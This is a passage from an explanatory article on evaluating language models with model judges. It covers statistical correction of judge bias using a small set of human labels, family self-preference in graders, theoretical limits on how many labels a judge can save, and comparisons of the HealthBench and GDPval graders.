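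Human evaluation at this level is also slow. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, and the main results used nine comparisons per task for each model, across 220 tasks. That is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or less if an expert ranked several models' work together. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, notes that a new group of experts would give somewhat different scores, and that the original experts may no longer be available when a new model comes out.

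### Correcting many model verdicts with a few human ones

Evaluators don't have to choose between human and model judgements. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, a small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of model verdicts gives a biased one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that combines them, using the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and then subtracting it. A version with an adjustable weight can be written as

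corrected win rate = H + λ × (J_large − J_small)

H is the win rate according to human labels on a small sample. J_small is the win rate according to the judge on the same sample, and J_large is the win rate according to the judge on a large set of other pairs. The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it applies the full correction.

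Suppose a judge compares a generator's answers with the baseline system's on 2,000 prompts and gives the generator a win rate of 62%. On another 200 prompts, both the judge and people compare the answers. The judge gives the generator 122 wins (61%) and people give it 106 (53%), so the judge's win rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 from 62 gives a corrected win rate of 54%.

The margin of error depends on how often the judge and people disagree on individual pairs. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 26 of the 200 pairs as wins and 10 as losses.

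| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | ±2.1 points, ignoring its bias |
| People alone | 53% | ±6.9 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 54% | ±6.2 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.6) | 53.6% | ±5.5 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but its estimate is far from the true value. With the best weight, the 200 human labels are as informative as about 320 would be without the judge. More model verdicts would help only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's bias.

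#### Why relatives need their own sample

Applying one correction to all generators doesn't work if the judge favours its own family. Suppose it overrates its relatives' win rates by 12 percentage points and other models' by 4. A human-labelled sample with equal numbers from both groups would put the judge's average bias at 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from every win rate would leave the relatives' rates 4 points too high and the others' 4 points too low, so the relatives would keep their 8-point advantage.

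The evaluator therefore needs human labels for both the relatives' answers and the other models' answers, with a separate correction for each group. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* for cases where a judge's accuracy differs between groups. A judge may be good at checking the capital of France, for example, but poor at assessing advice on cooking a hamburger. They sample each group separately, give each its own correction and weight, and combine the results according to the groups' sizes. This can narrow the margin of error, especially if the evaluator collects more human labels where the judge is less reliable.

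For a leaderboard, the safest choice is to have people label some answers from every generator, because a judge may favour some related models more than others.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction could save. They considered answers scored as right or wrong, with a random sample of human labels and any number of model verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, each human label can be worth at most

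1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so each label is worth at most two. An evaluator who needs about 1,070 human labels for a margin of 3 points would still need at least about 530, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge.

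A judge can agree with the true scores very often and still not reduce the number of labels needed by much. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and three judges each agree with the true scores 90% of the time.

| Judge | Wrong answers it catches | Right answers it rejects | Most each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.00 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 1.25 |
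| Strict | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 1.80 |

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. If a judge agrees with the true scores 85% of the time, it could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, an evaluator could trust the judge's ranking of two models only if they were more than 30 points apart. This is the worst case, and real judges' errors are usually more alike across models.

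A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge writes the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers is marked as an error, so the most accurate model ranks last.

In experiments, the saving was mostly below the theoretical limit of a factor of two. GPT-4 came close to the limit when judging some models on MT-Bench, but the saving on MMLU was often much smaller. Current flagship models exceeded the limit when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

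The limit isn't strict for pairwise comparisons, where the evaluated model's score is its win rate. If a model wins half its comparisons, the theorem doesn't apply, because most judges agree with people more than 50% of the time. But if the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, it needs about 85% agreement with people before each human label is worth more than two labels without the judge. At 66% agreement, each label is worth only 1.11.

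A judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the reduction could be up to a factor of four. But a benchmark for the newest models often has to rely on an older or weaker judge, and then the limit of two applies.

### Checking a grader from the developer's own family

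Developers often grade their models with another of their own models, then check the grader against experts. OpenAI's HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than physicians did, so GPT-4.1 graded its own answers in one of these comparisons.

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' labels, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physician's label with the share of the physician's "met" labels that the grader also marks "met". Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 applies the criteria much as physicians do. But the check covered only 34 criteria, while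 the full benchmark has about 48,000, and an overall F1 can't show whether the grader's mistakes favour OpenAI's models.

*MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used Google's Gemma 4 31B as its HealthBench grader. On the same physician labels, Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, about the same as the physicians' own 0.672. Yet its scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b differed from the ones OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 by 6.9 points upward on the full benchmark, 11.6 upward on its hard subset and 6.4 downward on the subset with the shared criteria.

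Separate runs of gpt-oss-120b may account for some of these differences. But the comparison shows that two graders can pass the same human check and still give quite different scores. It also shows little sign of family preference, since GPT-4.1 graded gpt-oss-120b, which is also an OpenAI model, more harshly than the other grader did on two of the three measures.

For GDPval, OpenAI used human experts for the main results and trained an automated grader as a cheaper option. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of notes on GDPval, says the grader is based on GPT-5 and agrees with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. The grader could be favoring its own model family, but agreement also tends to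 fall for stronger models from any company, because their work is harder to tell from a human's.

To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs to know whether a grader's errors raise or lower scores. Suppose it misjudges 20 of 100 answers from related models and 20 of 100 from other models. If it passes 15 bad answers from related models and fails 5 good ones, it overstates their pass rate by 10 percentage points. If its errors on the other models' answers split evenly, their pass rate is correct. The grader agrees with experts on 80% of answers in both groups, so the agreement rate doesn't show the bias.

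Smaller biases take many labels to detect. With 80% agreement, a developer would need about 1,250 expert-labelled answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in bias.

Some checks also rely partly on model labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for evaluating code in which every agent and judge comes from the same model family. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in the reference set. A model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with the reference set is mostly agreement with a model. The paper acknowledges this weakness, and also that it cannot distinguish faults common to all model judges from faults specific to this family. It describes repeating one of its main tests with other families as the most valuable follow-up.
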